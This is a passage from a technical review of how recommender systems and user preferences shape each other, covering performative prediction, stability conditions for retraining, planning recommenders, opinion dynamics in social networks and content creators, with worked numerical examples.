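Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no stable model, in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction θ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 produces outcomes of 1, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. That produces outcomes of 0, so retraining changes the prediction back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

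If users respond strongly but not abruptly and the parameters are bounded, a stable model exists. Finding one can be as hard as finding equilibria in general games, according to work that Farina and Perdomo cite.

These guarantees avoid both problems by letting the platform choose at random among several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have predicted the pooled data better. In the threshold example, using θ = 0.49 half the time and θ = 0.5 the other half gives an average squared error of about 0.255. The best single model for the pooled outcomes has an error of 0.25, so the mixture is nearly stable. This stability is only statistical, because people's outcomes still jump between 0 and 1.

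Farina and Perdomo prove that a nearly stable mixture always exists for convex losses, and that the platform can find one with a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 1,000 parameters, for example, would require on the order of 1,000 deployments, which would take more than three decades at 30 a year.

Hardt's remedy is to penalize large predictions by δ times the squared prediction. With squared error, the penalty increases m, so each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by s/(1 + δ) instead of s. For example, at s = 1.5 and c·q = 1, retraining without a penalty diverges. With δ = 1, the prediction settles at 2 and the users' response at 4. With δ = 3, they settle at 0.4 and 1.6. The penalty reduces drift by keeping predictions below users' actual responses.

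This works because users in Hardt's model respond in proportion to the size of the prediction. But if a feed only sorts videos by predicted watch time, shrinking all predictions by the same factor leaves the feed unchanged.

Convergence is also easier to guarantee when some of the data don't respond to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the factor sL/m becomes (1 − p)sL/m, where p is the smallest weight of the unresponsive data in any round. With p = 0.4, the maximum permitted sensitivity rises by two-thirds.

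### Users with memory

So far, the same model always produces the same data, however often the platform has used it. A person whose tastes have changed doesn't fit that assumption. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each round's data depend on both the current model and the previous round's data, with sensitivity s to each. Retraining then converges if

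s(1 + L/m) < 1.

When L = m, memory lowers the permitted sensitivity from 1 to 1/2. Their example adds memory to the worked case, so the average response y follows y(t+1) = 1 + s·y(t) + s·θ(t+1). The model sets its prediction θ(t+1) to the latest response y(t), so each change in θ is 2s times the one before. At s = 0.4, the prediction settles at 5, compared with 1.67 without memory. At s = 0.6, it grows without limit, although it would settle at 2.5 without memory.

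The general condition can be much too strict because it uses a single number, s, to bound both memory and influence. For a reader with α = γ = 0.15 and β = 0.7, s must be 0.7 because memory is the stronger of the two. If the recommender shows the reader's current opinion back to them, L/m = 1 and the theorem's factor is 1.4, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the actual loop gain is 0.85, which is below 1.

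Delayed reactions are less of a problem for convergence than lasting ones. Brown and colleagues also consider several groups of users, each responding to an older model than the group before it, and show that retraining still converges under the original condition, sL/m < 1.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to data that depend on the whole history of models. The test is again whether any single model would have predicted better on the same data. It doesn't account for how users would have changed under that other model, so it can't detect preference drift.

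### Fast and slow retraining

If retraining is slow relative to how quickly users respond, their behavior settles before each new model arrives. An analyst can then ignore the transition and apply the memoryless theory to the settled responses. In the example with memory, the settled response is (1 + sθ)/(1 − s), so its sensitivity is s/(1 − s). At s = 0.4, a unit change in θ has an immediate effect of 0.4 and an eventual effect of 0.67. A short experiment would measure 0.4 rather than the 0.67 that determines stability under slow retraining.

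Brown and colleagues turned this into a method in which the platform retrains its model only after users have nearly settled. They simulated three groups of 18,357 loan applicants. One group reacted immediately, and the other two reacted one and two rounds late. Waiting for all three reduced the number of retrainings at the two lower sensitivities tested, but retraining every round took less time overall. Waiting doesn't relax the general condition for users with memory, because (s/(1 − s))·(L/m) < 1 is equivalent to s(1 + L/m) < 1.

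If retraining is fast relative to how quickly users change, the recommender is nearly always up to date, and an analyst can treat the content as a direct function of the user's present state. The calculations with u = kx relied on this simplification.

When the speeds are similar, neither shortcut works, and a loop can be unstable even though it would be stable with much faster or much slower retraining. As an illustration, suppose a platform tries to counteract drift. Content gradually changes a user's habits, habits gradually change the preference, and the platform's estimate gradually follows the preference. The two changes in the user each have a time constant of one day, meaning that they cover about 63% of the remaining distance in a day, and the estimate has a time constant of T days. If K is the product of all the gains, a standard stability test gives

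K < 4 + 2T + 2/T.

The limit is lowest, at 8, when all three speeds are equal. With K = 10, the loop is stable if T is ten days or a tenth of a day. If T is between about 0.4 and 2.6 days, the corrections arrive out of phase and the preference swings more and more widely. For a loop that reinforces drift, the limit on K is 1 at every speed, the same bound as in the small-gain theorem.

The processes on a real platform run at different speeds. ByteDance's Monolith updated its parameters every few minutes, but Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large Chinese short-video platform where a typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, of which the user watches 120 for at least five seconds. At 30 deployments a year, or one about every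 12 days, such a user would see nearly 5,000 videos between deployments. That interval is not far from the weeks or months over which opinions are thought to shift.

### Can anyone measure the sensitivity?

Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to verify the sensitivity in practice, or even that users respond according to a fixed rule. Their theorem therefore guarantees only that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough.

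Hardt shows that under his assumptions two consecutive retrainings are enough to find s. If the predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, the second change is half the first, so s = 0.5. But this fails if s or people's underlying tastes change over time. The same three predictions could come from a platform with no influence on its users, if their tastes were already changing at a slowing rate.

Experiments offer a more direct approach. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by changing its algorithm:

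P = max over possible changes of the average distance between z and z′,

where z is a person's data under the present algorithm and z′ is what the same person's data would be after the change. Measuring it requires no model of the user and no knowledge of the firm's goals. If P is small, the firm can gain little accuracy by steering people, as the model that predicted 75% did.

Any single experiment gives only a lower bound on P and on s, because an untested change might have a larger effect. A convergence guarantee needs an upper bound, so an experiment can show that users are too sensitive for the theorem to apply but can't rule that out.

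In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such a lower bound for web search. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 volunteers used a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google. Swapping the top two results cut the first result's click rate from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half.

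These numbers also show why s is hard to define for a ranking. Suppose two results have predicted click rates that differ by 0.1 percentage points. Raising the lower prediction by slightly more than 0.1 points swaps the results, and the click rate of the displaced one might fall by 19 points, about 190 times the change in the prediction. The average response across many searches could be much smoother, because few results would be this close to swapping.

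Whichever result Mendler-Dünner and colleagues put first received the most clicks on average. They conclude that all the rankings they tested were close to performatively stable, at least if the search engine doesn't personalise its ranking. When sL/m is below 1 there can be only one stable model, so several self-confirming rankings suggest that the theorem's conditions don't hold for search. Google's order still seemed to reflect relevance best, since its top result received more clicks in first place than the others did when moved there.

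The experiment measured immediate clicks, not preference drift. The extension chose a new arrangement for each search, and the analysis assumed that one search didn't affect behaviour in the next. The researchers also recruited the participants personally or by email, so the sample wasn't representative.

*Causal Inference out of Control* (2023) uses control theory to identify assumptions under which researchers who can't run random experiments can still use ordinary records to estimate how far a platform steers consumption. But nobody appears to have published an estimate of s for a social media feed.

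## Recommenders that plan for future engagement

The click-counting recommender could leave a mildly favourable reader permanently on the "against" side because it never sacrificed immediate clicks for more clicks later. A planning recommender chooses content partly for its effect on later clicks. If some preferences produce more clicks than others, it has an incentive to change what the user wants.

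Suppose an outside event has just lowered the opinion of the same reader (anchor 0.3, α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.7) to −0.1. Two recommenders have its exact value and can show articles for or against. The one that maximises the next click shows an article against, which has a 55% chance of a click, while the planner shows one in favour, which has a 45% chance. The planner gets more clicks from the third article on and is ahead in total by the fifth. In the long run the reader settles at 0.65 and clicks 82.5% of the time under the planner, compared with −0.35 and 67.5% under the other recommender.

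In this case the planner also leaves the reader closer to the anchor, so planning does not always increase drift. But the planner does not take that distance into account. Carroll and colleagues say that some preferences may be worth more to a platform because it may have more content that satisfies them, or because strong preferences may produce more engagement than neutral ones. Without such differences, the platform has no incentive to shift preferences. If people click most on content that matches their opinion, and the platform has content for every opinion, it can get the most clicks by showing u = x, so planning does not increase clicks.

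### Adding up costs over time

Linear-quadratic control is the standard way to plan an input over an unlimited future. An engineer heating a house might define the cost as the squared temperature error plus the squared heating power, and look for the rule with the lowest total cost over all future time. If the temperature responds linearly, the best rule changes the heating in proportion to the error, by a factor the engineer can calculate in advance. Both parts of the cost are penalties, so the total stays finite only if the error dies away, which means the best rule also stabilises the temperature.

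Mariano and Frasca applied this method to recommendations in March 2026. In their model, four influences change a person's opinion on a topic: the anchor, the recommended content, the opinions of neighbours in the social network, and the person's own opinions on related topics. For one user and one topic, only the first two remain:

dx/dt = α(x0 − x) + γ(u − x).

Time is now continuous, so α and γ are rates and not shares of an average. The model sets γ to 1.

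The cost that the recommender tries to minimise has five terms, shown here for one user and one topic except in the last row.

| Term | Cost per unit of time | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −(weight)·x·u | Rewards content on the user's side, especially when both are extreme |
| Polarisation | (weight)·x² | Penalises opinions far from neutral |
| Drift | (weight)·(x − x_eq)² | Penalises distance from x_eq, where the opinion would settle without the recommender |
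| Exposure | (weight)·u² | Penalises strong content, to limit overexposure |
| Neighbours | (weight)·(difference in content)² | Penalises showing connected users different things |

The weights are value judgements. The polarisation term, for example, penalises a strong opinion even if the person reached it through careful thought.

The engagement term is a negative cost, and it breaks the link between the cheapest rule and stability. A platform that earns enough from extreme opinions may prefer that the "error" never dies away. Mariano and Frasca prove that the link survives if

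smallest drift weight + smallest polarisation weight > (largest engagement weight)² / (4 × smallest exposure weight),

where "smallest" and "largest" refer to all users and topics. The condition is sufficient, so a loop that fails it may still be stable.

### One user with an anchor at zero

Suppose α = γ = 1 and the anchor is neutral. The user then follows dx/dt = −2x + u. Let the engagement weight be w, let the drift and polarisation weights add up to 1, and let the exposure weight be 1. The cost per unit of time is

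−wxu + x² + u² = (u − wx/2)² + (1 − w²/4)x².

The condition comes from the right-hand side. If w is below 2, both terms are penalties, and the cost is positive unless x and u are both zero. If w is above 2, the second term becomes a reward for the user being away from neutral.

That reward is not yet enough to make the loop unstable, because the anchor keeps pulling the user back. To hold the user at x, the recommender must show u = 2x, which costs

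−2wx² + x² + 4x² = (5 − 2w)x².

Above w = 2.5 this cost is negative, so the platform gains for as long as it holds the user there. At w = 3 the cost per unit of time is −1 for a user held at 1 and −4 for a user held at 2. The cost keeps falling as the opinion becomes more extreme, so no policy is optimal.

For w below 2.5, the best rule is u = kx with k = 2 − √(5 − 2w), and displacements fade at the rate √(5 − 2w). The condition therefore fails for w between 2 and 2.5, even though the loop is stable there. Recovery slows as w approaches 2.5. A displacement halves in about 0.3 units of time at w = 0, but takes about 1.5 at w = 2.4.

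A recommender that minimised only the present cost would show u = wx/2 and stay stable up to w = 4. Planning lowers this limit to 2.5. Below w = 2, the planner responds less strongly to the user's opinion than the non-planning recommender does, with k = 0.27 instead of 0.5 at w = 1, because a displaced opinion adds to the planner's future cost. The two rules coincide at w = 2. Above that, a displaced opinion reduces future cost, so the planner responds more strongly.

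The next example compares the drift under the two recommenders. It moves the anchor to 0.3 and puts the whole penalty on x in the drift term, so the recommender is penalized for the distance between x and 0.3.

| w | Opinion settles at, without planning | Opinion settles at, with planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 1.9 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
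| 2.4 | 0.38 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | No optimum |

At w = 1, the planner keeps the user closer to the anchor than the recommender without foresight. At w = 1.9, where Mariano and Frasca's condition still holds, the planner moves the user 0.21 away from the anchor, while the one without foresight moves them only 0.01. At w = 2.4, the loop is stable around an opinion outside the scale from −1 to 1.

### When the best policy is a bad one, or doesn't exist

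Mariano and Frasca's July 2026 follow-up, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, examines what happens when the cost function no longer penalises every displacement.

In one example an optimal policy exists, but it makes an opinion grow forever. A single user has opinions on two topics. With one choice of the example's parameters, the first opinion follows dx/dt = −2x + u, plus a small influence from the second. The cost for the first topic is

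6.25x² − 5xu + u² = (u − 2.5x)².

Penalties and reward on this topic cancel exactly when the content is 2.5 times as extreme as the opinion, and the opinion then doubles about every 1.4 units of time. Any policy that stopped the growth would leave the platform with a net penalty. The user's opinion on the second topic returns to neutral under the same policy, so the loop would look stable to a platform that monitored only that topic.

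In another example, the cost has a lower limit that no policy reaches. The opinion follows dx/dt = −3x + u, and the cost is 3x² − 4xu + u². Holding the opinion still requires u = 3x and gives zero cost. Letting it fade slowly toward zero makes the total cost negative, and slower fading lowers the total further. For a user who starts at 1, the total cost is −0.95 if the opinion fades at a rate of 0.1, and −0.995 at a rate of 0.01. The limit is −1, but stopping the fading altogether brings the total cost back to zero, so there is no best policy. The earlier one-user example behaves this way at exactly w = 2.5.

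The July paper also adds a penalty, (u − x)², for content that is far from the user's current opinion. By the same holding-cost calculation, giving this penalty a weight of 1 in the one-user example raises the engagement weight w at which stability fails from 2.5 to 3. The paper's sufficient condition, adjusted for the new term, still requires w to be below 2, so a designer who relied on it alone would miss this improvement.

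Real opinion scales and the range of available content both have limits. If u must stay between −1 and 1, the user in the one-user example stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and an optimum exists again even at w = 3. The recommender shows the most extreme content on one side and holds the user at 0.5 or −0.5. These are the same two outcomes as in the earlier loop whose content reacted too strongly to the user. "Unbounded growth" in the linear model therefore means that the content reaches the end of the scale and the user moves as far as the anchor allows. The model correctly identifies when the neutral point becomes unstable, but it can't be used to predict how far a real person would move.

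### Predictive control

*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* uses *model predictive control* to keep the content on its scale. At each step, the controller calculates the best sequence of permitted inputs for a fixed number of future steps, applies only the first, and repeats the calculation from the new state. The paper uses this method instead of calculating the best rule and then cutting off any value outside the scale, because the cut-off rule would no longer be optimal.

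The recommender in this model shows the same item to everyone at each step, as a television channel does. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and the recommender minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the item and the users' opinions. Without planning, the best item is therefore the one at the average opinion. The planner looks 50 steps ahead and uses an exact model of how every user responds to content and to other users.

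In 1,000 simulated networks of 20 users, the planner always did slightly better than the recommender that didn't plan. Both changed opinions by similar amounts, so most of the influence in these simulations did not come from planning. In the most sparsely connected networks, the average user ended 0.5% away from where they would have settled without a recommender, while the largest shift was 92.5% with planning and 91.6% without planning.

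Planning mattered more in a network with one radical user, fixed at 0, and five easily influenced moderates who started between 0.59 and 0.83. The radical did not directly influence any of the moderates. The planner cut the long-run cost by 57% compared with the recommender that showed the average, and shifted opinions by 24.9% more on average. It couldn't move the radical and had to show everyone the same item, so it moved the moderates closer to the radical, where a single item could suit all six.

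The planner has an incentive to move users because they share a feed. With this measure of engagement, a personalised recommender could match every user and would gain nothing from moving them. The researchers doubt that a real platform could achieve the planner's gains, because it would have to know how stubborn the radical was. They expect a planner with a poor model of its users to do worse than simply showing the average.

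### Learning to shift preferences without a model

A recommender can plan without equations that describe its users. In reinforcement learning, software learns from experience which actions lead to the highest total reward over many steps. If changing a user's preference raises later engagement, the software can learn to change it, even though nobody specified that goal and no part of the program represents the preference.

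Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms estimate such effects before they deploy a new recommender. Their method works from records of what past users saw and chose:

1. They train a neural network to turn a user's history into a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. A fixed choice model converts those preferences into the chance of picking each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices that people actually made.
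3. To test a new recommender, they let it pick the next set of items for a recorded user, draw a simulated choice, add both to the history and repeat.

The network learns the dynamics from the records, so the method does not require an update rule such as mere exposure or biased assimilation. It does require a correct choice model and sufficiently varied past feeds. For example, the network could not learn from records of Ana and Ben's first ten visits that a change of feed would affect only Ana. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their network has to generalise to histories absent from its training data, and hope that platforms have logs from many different recommenders.

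The next step is to decide which shifts are a cause for concern. Instead of defining bad shifts, they list some that they consider safe and measure how far a recommender departs from them. In the notation used here, the measure is

D = sum over time of the average of u(t)·x(t) − u(t)·x_safe(t).

Here u(t) is the item the user picks, x(t) is the user's preference under the tested recommender, and x_safe(t) is the preference the user would have had under the safe alternative, such as a random feed. D is large if users like the items they pick much more than they would have with their safe preferences. For the reader whose opinion settled at 0.60 under one recommender and at 0.15 under a random feed, each article in favour (u = 1) adds 0.45 to D.

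A recommender that helped someone discover a lasting interest in jazz would also score badly. Carroll and colleagues accept this because no list of safe shifts is complete and the measure is meant to flag cases for investigation.

They tested the approach on simulated users, whose preferences followed a model from earlier research. The trained network predicted preference shifts almost as well as a method given the true dynamics. On the researchers' measure, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 35% worse than one that maximised immediate engagement, which scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty on D. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. The ranking suggests that planning can make drift worse, and that banning planning would solve only part of the problem.

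It is hard to tell how far real feeds plan in this way. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described optimising for long-term engagement as a growing trend, and cited work led by YouTube and Meta that had significantly improved performance in practice. More recent evidence is indirect. X's January 2026 code ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land, and Meta's researchers have tested adding a prediction of whether a post will make someone want to come back. Adding this prediction includes a future outcome in a single post's score, which could favour posts that build a habit, but it does not plan a sequence of posts. Neither example shows whether any major feed in 2026 plans such sequences.

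### Designing a stable loop without predicting it

A designer can sometimes guarantee stability without knowing the quantities needed to predict drift. For a user who follows the anchored linear rule, the feed u = kx is stable for positive k below 1 + α/γ, so any k between 0 and 1 is stable for every such user, however stubborn or suggestible. For example, with k = 0.5 and an anchor of 0.3, the opinion settles at 0.24 if α is twice γ, and at 0.05 if α is a tenth of γ. The feed is stable in both cases, but predicting the drift requires knowing the ratio α/γ, which no platform is known to have measured.

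Mariano and Frasca's condition on the weights has the same advantage, because it doesn't include α or γ. In the one-user example, the true limit on w is 2.5 when α = γ and falls towards 2 as the anchor weakens, so keeping w below 2 is safe in every case. But the platform can't calculate the best rule for those weights without knowing how users respond.

*Online feedback optimisation* removes part of that requirement. The controller changes its input a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the cost, and measures the system's response instead of calculating it from a model. A change in content affects the cost directly, through clicks on that content, and indirectly, through the opinions it eventually produces:

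total effect = direct effect + (change in settled opinion per unit of content) × (effect of opinion on cost).

In the one-user example, constant content u brings the opinion to u/2. The direct effect is then (2 − w/2)u and the total effect is (2.5 − w)u. A controller that follows the total effect brings the content back to neutral when w is below 2.5, the same limit as for the planner. If it followed only the direct effect, the limit would be 4, as for the recommender without foresight.

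Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, built such a recommender for a group of connected users. It tries to minimize a combination of lost clicks and a penalty on opinions outside a moderate range. It shows each user content with a fixed position for 60 steps and counts the clicks. Neural networks then use the click rates to estimate users' opinions and how clicks depend on content. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, estimates how much earlier changes in content have moved opinions. The recommender then adjusts the content slightly and repeats the process.

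The researchers prove that the content comes close, on average, to a point where no small change would lower the cost. How close depends on the errors in the estimates and on the random variation that the recommender adds to its content in order to learn. The proof doesn't require a particular update rule, but it assumes that opinions settle quickly at a single point whenever the content stays constant. This rules out biased assimilation, where the outcome depends on the user's initial leaning. The result is only locally optimal, so a different feed might be much better.

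The researchers simulated 15 users over 25,000 steps. Compared with a version that treated each user separately, the recommender achieved about 1.3% more engagement and a polarisation cost about 9.3% lower. Giving polarisation more weight reduced clicks only slightly, but about half of the simulated users were drawn to content close to their own opinion rather than extreme content. The researchers expect a larger loss of clicks if all users preferred extreme content.

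Once in operation, this recommender needs only clicks, but its neural networks must first learn how clicks relate to users' opinions. In the simulation, they learned from 500 trials of 100 steps each, in which every user saw content at a randomly chosen position and then reported their opinion. If each user received 100 recommendations a day, for example, collecting those data would take more than a year.

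One difficulty in planning for a whole network is that the best linear-quadratic rule generally makes each person's recommendations depend on everyone else's opinions. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, from September 2026, limits each recommendation to information from permitted parts of the network. Finding the best such rule is a hard optimisation problem, so its method searches instead for a rule with a certificate of stability.

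The certificate is a measure of the total distance from equilibrium that must fall at every moment, whatever the starting point. If it does, the loop returns to equilibrium, and the measure's initial value limits the cost of getting there. For the single user with a neutral anchor, x² is such a measure. Under u = kx it changes at the rate 2(k − 2)x², which is negative whenever k is below 2. To avoid checking a large network as a whole, the paper divides it into overlapping clusters and weights their checks so that they add up to the full check. The network is stable if every cluster passes, but it may still be stable if one fails, because the local checks are stricter than necessary.

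In a simulation with 20 users and three topics, two rules of this kind brought opinions to the same equilibrium as the rule that used everyone's opinions, but by different paths. The weights gave penalties of 2.2, well above the threshold of about 0.53 in the July paper's condition. The calculation also assumed that the platform knew every user's opinion, anchor and social ties, and it put no limits on how extreme the content could be. The certificate therefore guarantees that this model returns to equilibrium, but a platform would still need evidence that its users resemble the model.

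## Many users, social networks and content creators

When the plant is a population, its state includes every user's opinion. An analyst can then ask how far each person's opinion has moved or how opinions are spread across the population, and the two answers can be very different.

### Two readers who swap places

Suppose two readers, one with an anchor of 0.3 and the other with −0.3, use the click-counting recommender from the single-user case, with α = γ = 0.15 and ε = 0.05. Early clicks determine which kind of article each feed comes to show most, and the same formulas give the readers' long-run average opinions.

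| Leading articles, first and second reader | Opinions | Drift from no platform | Gap between readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | 0.30 and −0.30 | None | 0.60 |
| Against, for | −0.30 and 0.30 | −0.60 and +0.60 | 0.60 |
| For, against | 0.60 and −0.60 | +0.30 and −0.30 | 1.20 |
| For, for | 0.60 and 0.30 | +0.30 and +0.60 | 0.30 |

In the second row the readers have swapped opinions, so an anonymous survey would still show one person mildly in favour and one mildly against. In the third row each reader has drifted only half as far, but the gap between them has doubled.

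Personal drift is relevant to whether a recommender has changed what someone wants. To measure it, researchers must follow the same people and compare them with a baseline. Polarisation is how far apart people's preferences are, which matters for elections and for whether people can agree. Repeated surveys of different people can track polarisation, but they can't detect two people swapping preferences, because the overall spread stays the same.

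Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, showed that the same thing can happen in a large population. Their users follow the anchored linear rule and react most strongly to content close to their own opinion. The recommender starts with a random item, then repeats whichever past item got the strongest reaction, and tries a new random item at regular intervals. If the recommender never tries a second item, each user sees the first one forever, and their opinion settles between that item and the anchor.

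Let r = α/(α + γ) be the anchor's share in that final opinion. If users' anchors and the available content follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ, then

spread of final opinions = σ√(r² + (1 − r)²),

typical personal shift = σ(1 − r)√2,

where "typical" means the root of the average squared shift. When the anchor is very weak, r is close to 0. The spread is then still σ, but the typical person has moved by 1.41σ. At r = 0.5, the population has become 29% narrower and the typical shift is 0.71σ. At r = 0.9, neither the population nor its members have changed much. In simulations with exploration, Lanzetti and colleagues also found that the mismatch was strongest for weak anchors and faded as α grew.

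The population's opinions stay exactly the same only if the content is distributed like the users' original opinions. If most of the content leans one way, the population's opinions move that way too.

At the other extreme, the recommender picks a new random item at every step. Each item moves the person who sees it, so individual opinions keep changing even after their overall distribution settles. With no anchor and β = 0.8, the formulas by Lanzetti and colleagues give a spread of opinions a third as wide as the spread of the content. The opinions also form roughly a bell curve, even if the content comes in two opposed clusters, because each person averages over many items. If the recommender kept showing each person their first item, the population would end up as divided as the content.

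### Friends

People also influence one another directly. Let h be the weight of a friend's opinion, so that each of two friends follows

x(t+1) = αx0 + βx(t) + γu(t) + h·(friend's opinion),

with the four weights adding up to 1. The recommender shows each of them u = kx. To see what the friendship changes, split a small displacement of the pair into a shift of their average opinion and a shift in the difference between them (an illustration). Each step multiplies the first by β + h + γk and the second by β − h + γk. The average is therefore stable for positive k below 1 + α/γ, the same limit as for a single user, while the difference is stable up to 1 + (α + 2h)/γ.

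With α = γ = h = 0.15, these limits are 2 and 4. At k = 3, the friends' influence on each other gradually removes any disagreement between them but does not stop them from drifting together towards one end of the scale. Mariano and Frasca designed optimal recommenders for networks with the same kind of averaging between neighbours.

Friendships also make the "no platform" baseline ambiguous. It can mean that one person leaves or that everyone does, and the two give different amounts of drift because someone who deletes the app can still drift if their friends keep using it.

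### When a stronger recommendation backfires

Under the linear rule, the most distant content has the strongest pull. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, assumed instead that people tend to reject content far from their own view. They based this on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. In their model,

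x(t+1) = (1 − γ)·(average opinion in the user's network) + γ·u·exp(−κ(u − x(t))²),

where κ measures how narrow the range of acceptable content is. At κ = 4, an item at the user's own position counts in full, an item 0.5 away counts for 37% and an item 1 away for 2%.

Suppose a platform wants everyone to reach an opinion of 1 and shows everyone the same item u at every step. If all users share the opinion x, they are at an equilibrium when

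x = u·exp(−κ(u − x)²).

The point x = u is always an equilibrium. At κ = 4, it is the only one when u is below 0.7835. At that threshold, a second equilibrium appears near x = 0.22, and as u rises further, it splits into a stable and an unstable equilibrium. This creation of a pair of equilibria is called a *fold bifurcation*. The equilibrium at x = u stays stable throughout.

The table shows solutions of the equation at κ = 4, calculated here as an illustration.

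| Item shown | Stable shared opinions | Shared starting opinion needed to reach the item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Any |
| 0.8 | 0.80 or 0.14 | Above 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 or 0.05 | Above 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 or 0.02 | Above 0.70 |

A population that starts neutral ends up at 0.5 if the platform shows it an item at 0.5, but only at 0.05 if the item is at 0.9. Grünter and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated network of 20 people. The item at 0.5 brought the group to 0.5, while the effect of the item at 0.9 depended on where the group started.

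Neither γ nor the network appears in the equation for the equilibria, so a person without friends would have the same threshold. The network does make people settle together, though. Grünter and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that lasting disagreement is impossible when social influence is strong enough.

The low equilibrium depends on the questionable assumption that a rejected item counts as an item at 0, which pulls the user towards neutral, instead of dropping out of the average. If the user instead moved towards the item by γ·exp(−κ(u − x)²) times the distance to it, a rejected item would leave the opinion almost unchanged, and x = u would be the only shared equilibrium for every u. A distant audience would move very slowly, but it would not get stuck. There is also some evidence against the assumption that distant views have a weak pull. In experiments by Takács and colleagues,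 students moved further when the other person's opinion was more distant.

If people do respond as the model assumes, personalisation makes steering much easier. The best item for a single step is a little ahead of the user:

u = x/2 + √(x²/4 + 1/(2κ)), or 1 if that is smaller.

At κ = 4, a neutral user sees an item at 0.35 and a user at 0.5 sees one at 0.68. Grünter and colleagues prove that repeating this rule brings every user to 1 from any starting point. A platform that doesn't know κ can assume the highest plausible value, and users will still reach 1, but more slowly. Assuming too low a value can make the method fail, because the items are too far ahead of the user's opinion. The platform must also know each user's current opinion.

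### Users connected by what is popular

Even strangers influence one another if the recommender favours generally popular items. This is the only link between users in the simulations by Davidson and Ye, who ran each setting 50 times. In the main simulations, they gave the anchor a weight of 0.1 and divided the remaining 0.9 between the item and the user's present opinion according to how much of the item the user watched. For someone who watched half of a video, γ and β were therefore both 0.45.

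Davidson and Ye compared a population in which most people started near neutral (standard deviation 0.38) with one that was already polarised (standard deviation 0.52). They offered 21 stances, gave popularity half the weight in the ranking, and varied the exploitation level λ from 2 to 20.

The neutral population became more polarised as λ increased. Above λ = 16, the average distance from the mean opinion rose by 34% and the average squared opinion by 69%, which moved the typical opinion from about 0.38 to 0.49 away from neutral. The population that started out polarised became less so at every level tested. When the anchor's weight was 0.8 instead of 0.1, the effects were much smaller but followed a similar pattern.

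A single viral item could reverse the trend. In one run at λ = 14, an item with a stance of 0.1 became the most popular after about 800 steps, the recommender began showing it to everyone, and users' opinions moved towards its stance. Viral items in these simulations were nearly always close to neutral. Davidson and Ye's *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System and Users' Opinion*, a shorter account of the work, predicts that an extreme viral item would radicalise users instead.

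Less polarisation can also mean more personal drift. When a neutral item goes viral, users watch half of it each time, and the update rule gives a final opinion of 0.1x0/(1 − 0.45), or 0.18x0. For example, a user anchored at x0 = 0.8 would end up at about 0.15. Davidson and Ye's measures describe the population, so this counts as an improvement, even though the feed has moved that user most of the way to neutral.

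### Creators who follow their audience

So far, each item has had a fixed position. On a real platform, people make the content, and they can make more of whatever attracts an audience. De Pasquale and colleagues treat creators as a third part of the loop, alongside users and the recommender. They warn of a rich-get-richer effect, in which recommenders promote creators who already attract engagement and newcomers struggle to get noticed.

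A simple example uses the same two readers, with anchors of 0.3 and −0.3 and α = γ, and adds two creators who start at 1 and −1. Each creator moves gradually towards the average opinion of their own audience.

- With a random feed, both creators have the same audience on average, so both end up at 0. The readers settle around 0.15 and −0.15.
- If each reader sees only the creator on their own side, each creator ends up matching that reader. The readers stay at 0.3 and −0.3.

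When the articles were fixed, exploration reduced a single reader's drift because articles on both sides were always available. Here, random exposure gives both creators the same audience, which removes the difference between them. Personalisation keeps the content varied and, in this example, causes no drift.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, proved a more worrying result for biased assimilation, in which disliked content repels. Creators are arrows of length 1, like the users, and turn towards viewers who like their work and away from those who don't. The theorem has four conditions:

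- At every step, each user has at least some fixed probability p > 0 of seeing each creator.
- Any content that a user likes or dislikes moves them by a step size of at least ℓγ, however mild the reaction, where ℓ is a positive constant no greater than 1.
- γ is below 1/2, and the creators' step size is at most ℓγ/2.
- Creators respond only to whether a viewer likes or dislikes their work, not to how strongly.

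From almost every starting point, users and creators then end up in a single cluster or in two opposite ones. The clusters eventually become as tight as one likes. The proof has three steps:

1. Tight clusters last. A user who sees a creator from the opposite cluster dislikes the content and turns away from it, which means back towards their own cluster.
2. From almost any starting point, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to such clusters.
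3. If that sequence takes T steps and there are m users, it occurs with a probability of at least p^(mT). This number is tiny but positive, so given unlimited time the sequence will eventually occur.

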